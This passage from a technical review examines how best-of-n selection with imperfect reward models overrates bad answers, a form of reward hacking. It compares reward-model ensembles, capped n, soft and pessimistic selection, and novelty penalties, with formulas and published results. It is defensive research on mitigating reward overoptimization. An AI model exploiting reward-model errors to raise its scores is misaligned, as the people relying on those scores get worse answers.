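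Labeled answers can also be used to weight the members unequally. Wang and colleagues fit the weights to a small calibration set and allow negative ones, so a scorer that tends to score wrong answers higher can still contribute. If two members have identical errors and a third has independent errors of the same size, equal weights leave 56% of a single member's error variance. Giving half the weight to the third member leaves 50%. No set of weights that adds up to one can remove an error that affects all the members equally.

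*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of mixed scorers, which used 33 reward models and LLM judges to select among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. With correct labels for all the answers, learned weights beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 percentage points, because the scorers differed greatly in accuracy. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by an average of 20.1%.

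Their method, Weaver, estimates the scorers' accuracies mostly from how often they agree. It first turns each score into a vote for or against an answer. If p is the share of answers that are correct, and scorer i approves correct answers with probability aᵢ and wrong ones with probability bᵢ, then scorers i and j should both approve a fraction

p·aᵢ·aⱼ + (1 − p)·bᵢ·bⱼ

of all answers. Comparing these fractions with the observed ones for every pair of scorers gives estimates of a and b. Weaver needs only a few labeled questions to estimate p, and it reached an average accuracy of 87.7% across reasoning and mathematics tasks.

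The product terms assume that scorers' errors are independent given whether an answer is correct. If two scorers both favor confident wrong answers, they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the method can overestimate their accuracy. Weaver's results show that unequal weights can help when scorers vary widely in quality, but its estimates cannot reliably reveal a bias that most of the scorers share.

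Weighting made little difference in a smaller test by Afrin and Shihab. They compared six ways of using five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each grade-school math problem. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 of 120 test problems. The lowest score, the penalized mean and weights based on the members' error correlations each did so for 13, and the best single member for 9. Only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could not show which method was better. Averaged over all possible choices of members, ensembles of five still beat single reward models by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

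### Ensembles, larger reward models and more labels

An ordinary ensemble of k members needs k fine-tuning runs and k times as much scoring as a single reward model. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical for best-of-n, since organizations usually train only one reward model for each domain. The objection is strongest for specialized domains. For general tasks, developers can combine existing open models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues did, which leaves only the extra scoring.

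Sharing most of the network makes an ensemble much smaller. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten reward heads, small output layers that each give a score, to one two-billion-parameter model. The ensemble takes up about 9 GB, compared with 90 GB for ten separate models. Each head has about 2,048 trainable parameters, enough for one weighted sum of the shared network's outputs. The average of ten such sums is also a weighted sum, so under the mean rule the ten heads are equivalent to one head with averaged weights. The extra heads can make a difference only when the rule uses their disagreement. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on one model reduced overoptimization, but it tested them in reinforcement learning.

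Weight averaging combines the members' parameters into one model, which scores each answer once. Afrin and Shihab describe it as an alternative to averaging scores that takes less computation. Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had applied it only to members with the same pretraining, which are less diverse than members with different pretraining. Another option is to train a small model to imitate the ensemble, though a successful imitation also reproduces the errors the members share. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model that kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by up to 99.97%.

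These options can be compared with improving a single reward model.

| Option | Main cost | Errors it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning seeds | k fine-tuning runs; k times the scoring | Accidents of fine-tuning |
| New pretraining seeds | k pretraining runs as well | Accidents of pretraining too |
| Several heads on one model | Very little | Accidents in the final layer |
| Models from several developers | k times the scoring | Faults specific to one model or dataset |
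| One larger reward model | More pretraining; slower scoring | Errors that smaller models share |
| More labels | Human judgments | Accidents of the existing comparisons |

In the worked example, each member ranks 75% of pairs correctly. Five members together select as well as one reward model with 79% accuracy, and infinitely many select as well as one with 80.4%. A single model therefore beats any number of the original members if greater size or more labels can raise its accuracy by more than about five percentage points. Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble still usually takes less compute, because fine-tuning copies of an existing model requires far less than pretraining a larger one. Increasing size alone also doesn't reliably help. In the *HARVE* tests, a 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse in most categories than several models less than half its size.

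Drawing more answers is another way to use the same computation. Under the same assumptions, a single member needs about 140 answers to match the true reward that five members achieve with 64. Scoring a finished answer takes one pass through the reward model, while writing it takes one pass through the language model for every token, so four additional scores per answer will often take less computation than 76 additional answers. The ensemble's advantage is larger if the private errors are heavy-tailed, because drawing more answers then also increases the risk of selecting one that the single member badly overrates.

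## Choosing less greedily: smaller n and soft selection

An ensemble changes the scores, but one can also keep a single reward model's scores and select less aggressively, either by drawing fewer answers or by sometimes returning an answer that did not score highest. Both methods return very high-scoring answers less often. This helps if the reward model is unreliable at high scores, but makes the returned answers worse if it is reliable there.

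### Capping n

With labelled answers, it is easy to find a good cap on n. The subset estimator gives the expected true reward at every n up to the size of the labelled pool, and the cap is the n where this curve peaks. The curve is noisy, so its peak overstates what the cap will gain, just as the selected answer's score overstates its quality. One therefore has to test the cap on other prompts.

Gui and colleagues ran this test on the 65 pairs of task and reward model in their survey, splitting each pair's data into two halves. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were less accurate than average. If so, they capped n at the best value for that half, and otherwise they left it at 32. They measured the result on the other half, then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

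Averaged over all 65 pairs, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.68. Nearly all of the gain came from the six pairs, all on Python programs, where the top answers were worse than average. Accuracy on those six rose by 9.2 points. Choosing the best n for each pair with hindsight would have raised it by 9.3, so the caps lost almost nothing on new data. For four of the six reward models the best n is 1, so most of the gain came from not using the reward model at all.

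Gui and colleagues compared the cap with a form of soft selection, which picks at random from all 32 answers but favors higher-ranked ones. It gained 0.68 points over all 65 pairs and also 9.2 points on the six. It therefore lost about 0.2 points on average on the other 59 pairs, where the cap changed almost nothing. The overall difference between the two methods could be due to chance, but the cap takes less compute because the language model writes fewer answers.

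### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n answers as usual and then returns answer i with probability

exp(β·Sᵢ) / ( exp(β·S₁) + … + exp(β·Sₙ) ).

The constant β, which is unrelated to the β in the gold-model law, sets how sharply the rule favors high scores. At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n, or hard selection.

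Suppose three candidates score 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0, and their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1.

| β | Chance of returning each answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 51%, 42%, 7% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 73%, 27%, 0% | 0.54 |
| Hard selection | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 |

Hard selection returns the worst answer because it scores 0.2 points above the next one. Soft selection treats so small a lead as nearly a tie and gains 0.91 in true reward on average, though picking at random would have done slightly better. If the true rewards of the top two answers were swapped, hard selection would get 2 and soft selection at β = 1 would get 1.09, a loss of 0.91. Softening therefore helps only if the top scorer is, on average, worse than the answers that would replace it.

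At β = 1, the odds of selecting one candidate over another equal the Bradley–Terry odds that a judge prefers it. As in that model, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, whereas hard selection would still pick the same candidate. So a β that works for one reward model can make selection far too sharp or too soft with another.

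### The link to the KL-regularized optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims for a high score with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. One common form of the objective is

average score − KL/β.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which gave the ceiling on the gain in reward, also gives the best possible distribution here. With f = β·S, it shows that β times the average score, minus the KL divergence, is at most log E[e^(βS)]. The two sides are equal for the tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by e^(βS) and rescales the results to sum to one.

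*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that hard best-of-n has a form similar to that of the tilted distribution. Both multiply the reference probabilities by a factor that never decreases as the score rises. This factor depends on the score's rank in hard best-of-n and on the score itself in the tilted distribution.

Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, because the rescaling requires a sum over every answer the model could write. Soft best-of-n replaces that sum with one over the n answers drawn. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and soft best-of-n is at most

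sinh²(β/2) / n.

At β = 2 and n = 64, the bound is 0.02 nats, so the approximation is very close. At β = 10, it is 86 nats and guarantees nothing. A larger β makes selection depend on rarer answers, which take more draws to find.

A model with three possible answers illustrates the advantage of soft selection over hard selection. The answers have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has an average score of 0.24 and a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, while the tilted distribution reaches about 0.32 for the same KL divergence. Hard selection uses only the order of the scores, so much of its KL divergence comes from making the middle answer more common, although that answer scores little better than the worst one. In this example, hard selection comes close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence only when n is around 50. However,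 the score here is a proxy, and a method that raises it more efficiently can also exploit its errors more efficiently.

For a fixed β, soft selection has a ceiling that hard selection lacks. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its KL divergence from the reference policy by

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−βM)) ),

where scores run from 0 to M. As n grows, this approaches β·M. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 2, the selected answers can never move more than 2 nats from the reference policy, even with a million draws.

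The ceiling disappears if the scores are heavy-tailed. The average of e^(βS) is then infinite, and the gap between the two highest scores keeps growing with n. Eventually the top scorer gets almost all of the probability and soft selection becomes hard selection, which does the most harm when scores are heavy-tailed. Applying the formula to ranks instead of raw scores avoids this, because no rank can exceed 1.

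### What softening costs when the scores are sound

Under independent normal or Laplace error, expected true reward never falls as the score rises. The highest-scoring answer is then the best choice in every set of candidates, and giving some probability to other answers cannot raise expected true reward.

The normal model shows how large the loss can be. With true reward and error both of variance 1, the selected answer's expected true reward is half its expected score under any rule that uses only the scores. Tilting the score distribution by e^(βS) raises its mean by β times its variance, which is 2β here. Soft best-of-n has a lower average score than the tilted distribution at every n, because drawing a finite set makes the highest scores harder to reach. Its expected true reward therefore stays below β, however many answers it draws. At β = 1 that limit is 1.0, which best-of-8 already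 reaches, and best-of-64 reaches 1.66.

With Laplace error, the loss from choosing less greedily can be much smaller. In the example where half of the answers are correct, every answer that scores above 1 has the same chance of being correct, so moving probability among those answers doesn't change the chance of selecting a correct one.

### Regret bounds

How sharp the rule should be thus depends on how wrong the scores are. Aminian and colleagues express this as a bound on regret, the difference between the best achievable true reward and the expected true reward of the answer returned. For soft best-of-n,

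regret ≤ √ε_β·(√C_S + √C_R) + 2M·√( ½·log(1 + (C_S − 1)/n) ) + log(C_R)/β.

C_S is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of producing a top-scoring answer, and C_R is defined the same way for a truly best answer. ε_β is an average of the squared errors that gives more weight to large errors as β grows.

The first term is the loss from errors in the scores. The middle term is the loss from drawing too few answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The last term is the loss from not always taking the top scorer. For hard selection the last term vanishes, but ε becomes the largest squared error on any answer the model could write, however improbable. Softening the selection removes some of this worst-case error but adds the loss in the last term.

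If the reward model makes no errors, hard selection has the better bound. Otherwise, soft selection has the better bound only when the reduction in ε is large enough to outweigh the last term. A lower upper bound doesn't prove a better result, and these bounds are loose. If the policy produces a top-scoring answer 1% of the time and a truly best one 1% of the time, the first term is 20·√ε, which exceeds the range of true reward unless √ε is below 5% of that range.

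Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment with OLMo-2 1B as the reference policy and a language model's judgments as the true reward. They did not report overoptimization with ArmoRM, a strong reward model. With Beaver 7B, a weaker one, hard selection got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose Best-of-Poisson as an alternative with a single setting, μ. It draws a random number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The method generates μ + 1 answers on average, and because μ can take any positive value, it can select more gently than best-of-2.

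The density of the winner's rank follows from averaging the best-of-n density over k:

Σ e^(−μ)·μᵏ/k! · (k + 1)·uᵏ = (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u − 1)).

The Best-of-Poisson density has the same exponential factor as a distribution tilted by rank, and its other factor, μu + 1, changes slowly. The tilted distribution has the lowest possible KL divergence for a given average rank. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two numerically at equal average rank and found that the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson was at most 0.007 nats higher.

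Best-of-n left little room for improvement, though. Best-of-4 has an average rank of 80% and a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, and the tilted distribution reaches the same rank with 0.62 nats. Best-of-Poisson is mainly a finer way to set the selection pressure. If the reward model overrates bad answers at the top ranks, true reward still falls once μ is large enough.

HedgeTune finds the setting where true reward peaks. It needs a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true score, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. For best-of-n, differentiating the rank-curve formula for V(n) with respect to n gives the condition

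∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. Raising n therefore makes winners above that rank more common and winners below it less common. At the peak, these two effects on true reward cancel. For the rank curve Q(u) = u − ½·u¹⁰⁰, they cancel at n = 15.3, so the best whole number is 15.

For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true reward and rank have zero covariance among the answers returned. β should rise if the covariance is positive, because higher-ranked answers are still better on average, and fall if it is negative. HedgeTune solves each condition numerically, for example by bisection. It doesn't need the language model's probabilities, and it needs true scores only once, for calibration. These scores can come from a stronger reward model or an LLM judge, but then the calibrated setting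 inherits any errors that model or judge shares with the proxy.

Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that is too strong. It states that true reward has at most one turning point as the setting varies, whatever the true reward function. The rank curve Q(u) = u − ½·u¹⁰⁰ + ½·u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ satisfies their conditions, but its best-of-n reward rises to 0.87 at about n = 15, falls to 0.59 near n = 1,000 and reaches 0.96 by n = 100,000. By the shape-transfer theorem, the claim holds if the rank curve turns only once. Otherwise the search may find a low point or a lesser peak, so it is safer to compute true reward across the whole range of settings.

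In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring answers, where true reward fell as the score rose. When this exception covered the top 5% of answers, soft selection at the best β raised true reward by about 10% over hard selection with n of about 50. The result mainly confirms the calculation, because the researchers built the mismatch between score and true reward into the data.

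They also repeated Coste and colleagues' gold-model experiment, using 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true reward peaked and then fell, soft selection with a well-chosen β reached the peak value and avoided the decline. The best β was 0 when the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout.

Soft selection can be expected to do little more than match best-of-n's peak value. For Q(u) = u − ½·u¹⁰⁰, the best soft rule based on ranks reaches a true reward of 0.87 with unlimited draws, and best-of-15 reaches the same. The nearly equal gains from capping n and from soft selection in the survey by Gui and colleagues are consistent with this. When labels are available to tune either one, capping n usually gives the same benefit with far fewer draws.

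### Setting β's effect from the scores alone

Caps and HedgeTune need true scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule for each prompt without any labels. They scale scores to run from 0 to 1 and return an answer with probability proportional to

[ 1 + (α − 1)·β·S ]^( 1/(α − 1) ),

where α lies between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, this becomes e^(βS), the weight in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it becomes 1 + β·S, which rises only linearly. With β = 10, an answer that scores 1.0 is 148 times as likely to be returned as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential weight, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely under the linear weight.

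The value of α depends on a Hill estimate, computed from the distances between the top K scores and the maximum of 1. Writing S₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th highest score, it is

κ = average over i = 1, …, K of log( (1 − S₍K+1₎) / (1 − S₍ᵢ₎) ).

Hsu and colleagues set K to √n. With 16 answers, for example, suppose the five highest scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60. The distances from 1 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, and κ is 1.16. The rule then sets

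α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a constant. With κ₀ = 0.5, α is 1.70, so selection is fairly cautious.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many scores lie close to the maximum. This is different from heavy-tailed error. They argue that when high scores are plentiful, greedy selection gains little and can do harm, but when they are rare, a less greedy rule would seldom return one.

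The experiments with Best-of-Tails covered GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm, with n up to 1,024 and several combinations of language model and reward model. Hard and soft selection typically raised true reward at first and then lowered it. The linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline, and it reached higher true reward than the linear rule.

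These results are encouraging for a method that needs no labels, but κ is the same whether the scores crowded near the maximum belong to correct answers or to wrong ones that the reward model overrates. In the tests with answer checkers, κ₀ was the median of κ across prompts, so about half of the prompts get an α above 1.5 however good the reward model is. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy below about 50 answers and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

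### Tempering and tilting

Soft best-of-n trusts the reference policy in one fixed way, by drawing candidates from it. Wang and colleagues add a setting for how much to trust its probabilities. If p is an answer's probability under the reference policy, their target distribution is proportional to

pᵗ · e^(βS).

Raising p to the power t is called tempering, and multiplying by e^(βS) is the tilting already described. Because the candidates are drawn from p itself, the selection step weights each one by only the remaining factor, exp( (t − 1)·log p + β·S ). At t = 1 this is soft best-of-n. A larger t favors answers with high probability under the language model. With more scorers, each score gets its own weight in the exponent. Wang and colleagues call the general form SLOP, for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, and fit the weights by gradient ascent on a small set of labelled answers.

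They tested a faulty scorer on multiple-choice science questions with images. The reference policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, chose the right option 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely option. They controlled how often a synthetic scorer picked the right option, fitted t and β on 200 questions, and evaluated them on 4,041 others. With β restricted to positive values, accuracy fell towards that of the language model alone as the scorer became less reliable. With t also fixed at 1, which is essentially HedgeTune, the best β fell to 0 once the scorer's accuracy was 40% or lower, roughly the level of guessing.

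Allowing a negative β improved the results further, because a scorer that is right less often than chance provides evidence about which option is wrong. This works only if the labels show that the scorer is worse than chance and it remains so on new questions.

The other experiment separates the effect of better scores from that of softer selection. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each GSM8K problem, and all four scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy averaged over n from 20 to 200.

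| Model writing the answers | Best ordinary best-of-n | Fitted weights, soft | Fitted weights, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

With the same fitted weights, hard selection did better than soft selection for all four models, though the differences were small for the last two. Once the weights had corrected the scores, randomness in the selection only reduced accuracy. None of the scorers was a trained reward model, so the result may not hold for one whose highest scores are seriously flawed.

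### A test in robot control

Khattar and colleagues tried softer selection and new weights on their simulated robot tasks, with n fixed at 75. They divided the scores by a typical spread for each kind of simulator error, to make β roughly comparable across errors. They tested β at 0.5, 2, 8 and 16, and the table shows the setting they highlight for each error.

| Simulator error | β | Tasks completed safely, hard → soft | Episodes with a safety violation, hard → soft |
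|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. At β = 0.5, most of the benefit of selection disappeared. No single β was best for every error and both measures. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation.

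Even that may be an overstatement, because each percentage comes from only 600 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of a difference in safe completion is about 2.9 points. The largest improvement is 4.4 points, and it is inflated because it is the best of four settings evaluated on the same episodes. With either of the two arm errors, soft selection also completed more tasks safely than hard selection did with a perfect simulator (49.8%), so undoing the simulator's errors can't explain the whole improvement in those two cases. The rest may be due to chance or to the scoring rule, which covers only the next five control steps and can be a poor target even when the simulator is accurate.

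New weights for safety and progress, fitted much as in SLOP, worked well on only one group of tasks. When the arm responded too strongly, hard selection with the original weights safely completed 70% of the hardest human-interaction tasks, and the fitted weights raised this to 86%. Across all 57 held-out tasks with the same error, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm responded too weakly, the fitted weights lowered safe completion and increased violations.

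## Penalizing unfamiliar candidates: regularized and pessimistic selection

Soft selection, as Khalaf and colleagues apply it, uses only the scores, so it treats all high scores as equally unreliable. A reward model is probably less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on, which suggests lowering only the scores of unfamiliar answers. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is one sign that a score is unreliable. Other methods need only one reward model and measure unfamiliarity by comparing answers with the reference policy's usual output.

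### Adding a bonus for resembling the other samples

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, borrowed a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers use in machine translation. It draws n answers and returns the one most similar, on average, to all of them, without a reward model. Regularized best-of-n adds this average similarity to the score and returns the answer with the highest

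S(y) + γ · (1/n) · Σ U(y, yᵢ).

U is the similarity of two answers, computed from their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). At γ = 0 the rule is ordinary best-of-n, and at very large γ the reward model has no effect on the choice.

Suppose three of four answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. Counting each answer's similarity of 1 to itself, the first three each average 0.825 and the fourth averages 0.625. If the fourth answer scores 0.1 higher than the next best, it loses its lead once γ exceeds 0.5.

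Average similarity measures closeness to the reference policy because the n answers are a sample from that policy. The formal version uses the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The only way to turn the sample into a policy that always returns y is to move each answer's 1/n probability to y. The Wasserstein distance is therefore the average distance from y to the n answers, and the answer with the highest average similarity minimizes it.

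A more obvious penalty is KL divergence from the reference policy. For a rule that always returns y, this is minus the log-probability of y, so the penalty favors probable answers. Jinnai and colleagues tried this penalty and found only marginal gains over best-of-n. Log-probability depends heavily on exact wording, so KL divergence treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different answers even though they mean the same thing. In their data, an answer's log-probability was almost uncorrelated with its distance from the center of the sample's embeddings, while average similarity had correlations with that distance of −0.57 to −0.85.

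For the main test, Mistral 7B and the smaller Dolly 3B generated up to 128 answers to each prompt from AlpacaFarm and from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Three open reward models served as proxies and a fourth, Eurus, as the gold model. The proxies were weak, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with Eurus on AlpacaFarm. In most settings, regularized best-of-n reached a higher gold score than best-of-n or similarity alone. Setting γ requires gold scores, but ten prompts were enough to find a value that beat best-of-n.

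The advantage disappeared when the proxy was good. When the proxy's rank correlation with the gold model was 0.66, the best γ was close to zero. A proxy trained on 4,000 noise-free comparisons did equally well with or without the similarity term.

These gains don't establish that the rule works by avoiding overrated answers. Minimum Bayes risk decoding improves answers in many tasks without any reward model, because answers that resemble many others are often better. The similarity term may therefore help by acting as a second scorer, and either effect would raise the gold score. The method also compares every pair of answers, so the number of comparisons grows with n². At n = 128, the comparisons took only about 2 seconds, while writing the answers took 134.

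### Coverage and how far best-of-n can be trusted

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on two quantities, the first of which is ε, the root-mean-square error of the scores over the reference policy's answers. For simplicity, let true rewards and scores run from 0 to 1.

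The second is coverage, which describes how readily the reference policy writes the answers one hopes to find. Choose a target policy that one would like to match, and let p be an answer's probability under the target and q its probability under the reference policy. Then

C = average of p/q over the target's answers.

If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct and the target writes only those, in the same proportions, every ratio is 10, so C = 10. A small C means good coverage. Uniform coverage, C∞, is the largest ratio rather than the average, so it can be far larger. If 99% of the target's answers have a ratio of 2 and the other 1% have a ratio of 1,000, C is about 12 but C∞ is 1,000.

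Regret is now the target's expected true reward minus that of the returned answer. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below ¼·ε·√C. For best-of-n they prove an upper bound which, ignoring constant factors, is

C·log(1/ε)/n + √n·ε.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few answers. The second limits the loss from scoring errors. It holds because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. Let g be the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. The average size of the error among winners is the average of g·|error| over the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average of g². Since g averages 1 and never exceeds n, the average of g² is at most n.

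Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (C·ε²)^(1/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, n is about 100 and regret is about 0.1, while the lower limit for any rule is of order ε·√C, or 0.03. Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case best-of-n cannot improve on the (C·ε²)^(1/3) rate, even with the ideal n.

An invented pool of answers shows how a large n does harm.

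| Kind of answer | Share of the policy's answers | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overrated | 1% | 1.0 | 0 |

The root-mean-square error is only 0.1. Expected true reward rises from 0.44 at n = 1 to 0.62 at about n = 16, then falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and almost to zero at n = 1,000. A similar pool exists for other values of n. If a share 1/n of the answers are overrated by √n·ε, they add ε² to the mean squared error, but best-of-n returns one of them about 63% of the time, so the loss is of order √n·ε, as in the bound.

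The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that some reward model with a given ε will fail at a given n, not that all of them will. Independent normal error never produces such a decline.

When uniform coverage is good, best-of-n comes close to the lowest regret that any selection rule can guarantee. The first term of the bound then shrinks like e^(−n/C∞), so n only needs to be somewhat larger than C∞, and regret is about ε·√C∞ up to a logarithmic factor. On pass-or-fail tasks, the target that produces only correct answers has the same ratio everywhere, so C∞ equals C. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore nearly optimal on tasks where an answer checker exists.

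### InferenceTimePessimism

Best-of-n uses n both to find good answers and to limit the damage from errors. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. Its target distribution maximizes

average score − τ·(C′ − 1)/2,

where C′ is the coverage of the new distribution itself, computed like C with the new distribution as the target. The second factor, (C′ − 1)/2, is the chi-squared divergence, which rises faster than KL divergence when selection makes rare answers common. The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by

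max( 0, (S − c)/τ ),

with the cutoff c chosen so that the multipliers average 1. A larger τ makes selection more cautious. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw n answers, score them and find the cutoff c at which their multipliers average 1.
2. Go through a set of answers in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest multiplier possible, (1 − c)/τ.
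3. Return the first accepted answer, or one further random answer if none passes.

In the pool above, τ = 0.032 gives c = 0.53. Good answers get a multiplier of 8.5, overrated ones 14.8 and ordinary ones zero. Good answers make up 85% of what the algorithm returns and overrated ones 15%, so the expected true reward is 0.68. More draws don't change these shares.

| τ | Ordinary | Good | Overrated | Expected true reward |
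|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 73% | 27% | 0.58 |
| 0.032 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 45% | 7% | 0.56 |

Ignoring constants, the algorithm's regret is at most

ε·√C + τ·C + ε²/τ

once n is larger than roughly 1/τ. Setting τ = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε·√C, which matches the limit for any rule. Since n does not appear, the guarantee holds for every larger n, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonic. It does not mean that true reward never falls. If the algorithm does better than the bound at a moderate n, further draws can lower true reward, but not below the bound. The ideal τ also depends on ε and C, which a user rarely knows.

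The algorithm is a form of soft selection with a linear weight and a cutoff. It protects against rare overrated answers by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. Despite its name, it doesn't check answers for signs of unfamiliarity, so two answers with the same score get the same multiplier, however strange one of them is.

In the experiments, several small language models wrote about 20,000 answers to each problem from GSM8K, MATH and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and four reward models scored the answers. With Mistral 7B on GSM8K, accuracy changed as follows relative to unselected answers.

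| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12% | +4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +22% | +25% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +58% | +57% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +64% | +53% |

The pessimistic rule was more accurate than best-of-n in 28 of the 44 reported combinations of task, language model and reward model, less accurate in 15, and tied in one. Many of these differences are within the margin of error. With OASST, the weakest reward model, the pessimistic rule was more accurate in 10 of 11 combinations and tied in the other. With ArmoRM, it was more accurate in only 4 of 11.

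The comparison is biased toward pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best τ for each combination but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They report that the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen. So the practical advantage of pessimism is that it protects against setting n too high, not that it gives better answers than a well-chosen n would.

### Learning what typical answers look like

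Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it restricts all rare answers alike. Their alternative, called caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and lowers its score accordingly. It reverses a reinforcement learning technique in which programs explore by seeking situations where a learned predictor makes large errors.

The predictor is a small network that tries to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, the list of numbers at one of its middle layers. Yu and colleagues trained it on answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training problems. No labels are necessary, because the reward model itself supplies the numbers to predict. On a new answer, the squared prediction error serves as the novelty penalty, and best-of-n selects the highest value of

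S − λ·(prediction error).

The predictor should be accurate on answers like those in its training data and inaccurate on others. The penalty takes about as much computation as the score, and total computation grows only in proportion to n.

On GSM8K, where accuracy with OASST had risen and then fallen, the penalty removed most of the decline. The table gives accuracy at n = 512, with the peak over all n in brackets. All three benchmarks used the same predictor, which was trained only on GSM8K.

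| Benchmark | Score only | Penalty only | Score and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 80.3% (81.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 22.1% (22.9%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the peak of ordinary best-of-n by 3.3 points, so capping n could not have matched it. The middle column is more puzzling, because choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks.

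One likely explanation is formatting, since most of the language model's own answers probably end in the form the checker requires. The long, wrong answer without the required last line, which the reward model had ranked first of 1,000, fell to 996th after the penalty. A short, correct, properly formatted answer to another problem rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues interpret these changes as the penalty detecting answers that only superficially resemble good ones. But a simple filter for the last line might have produced much of the same gain, and the main experiments don't include one.

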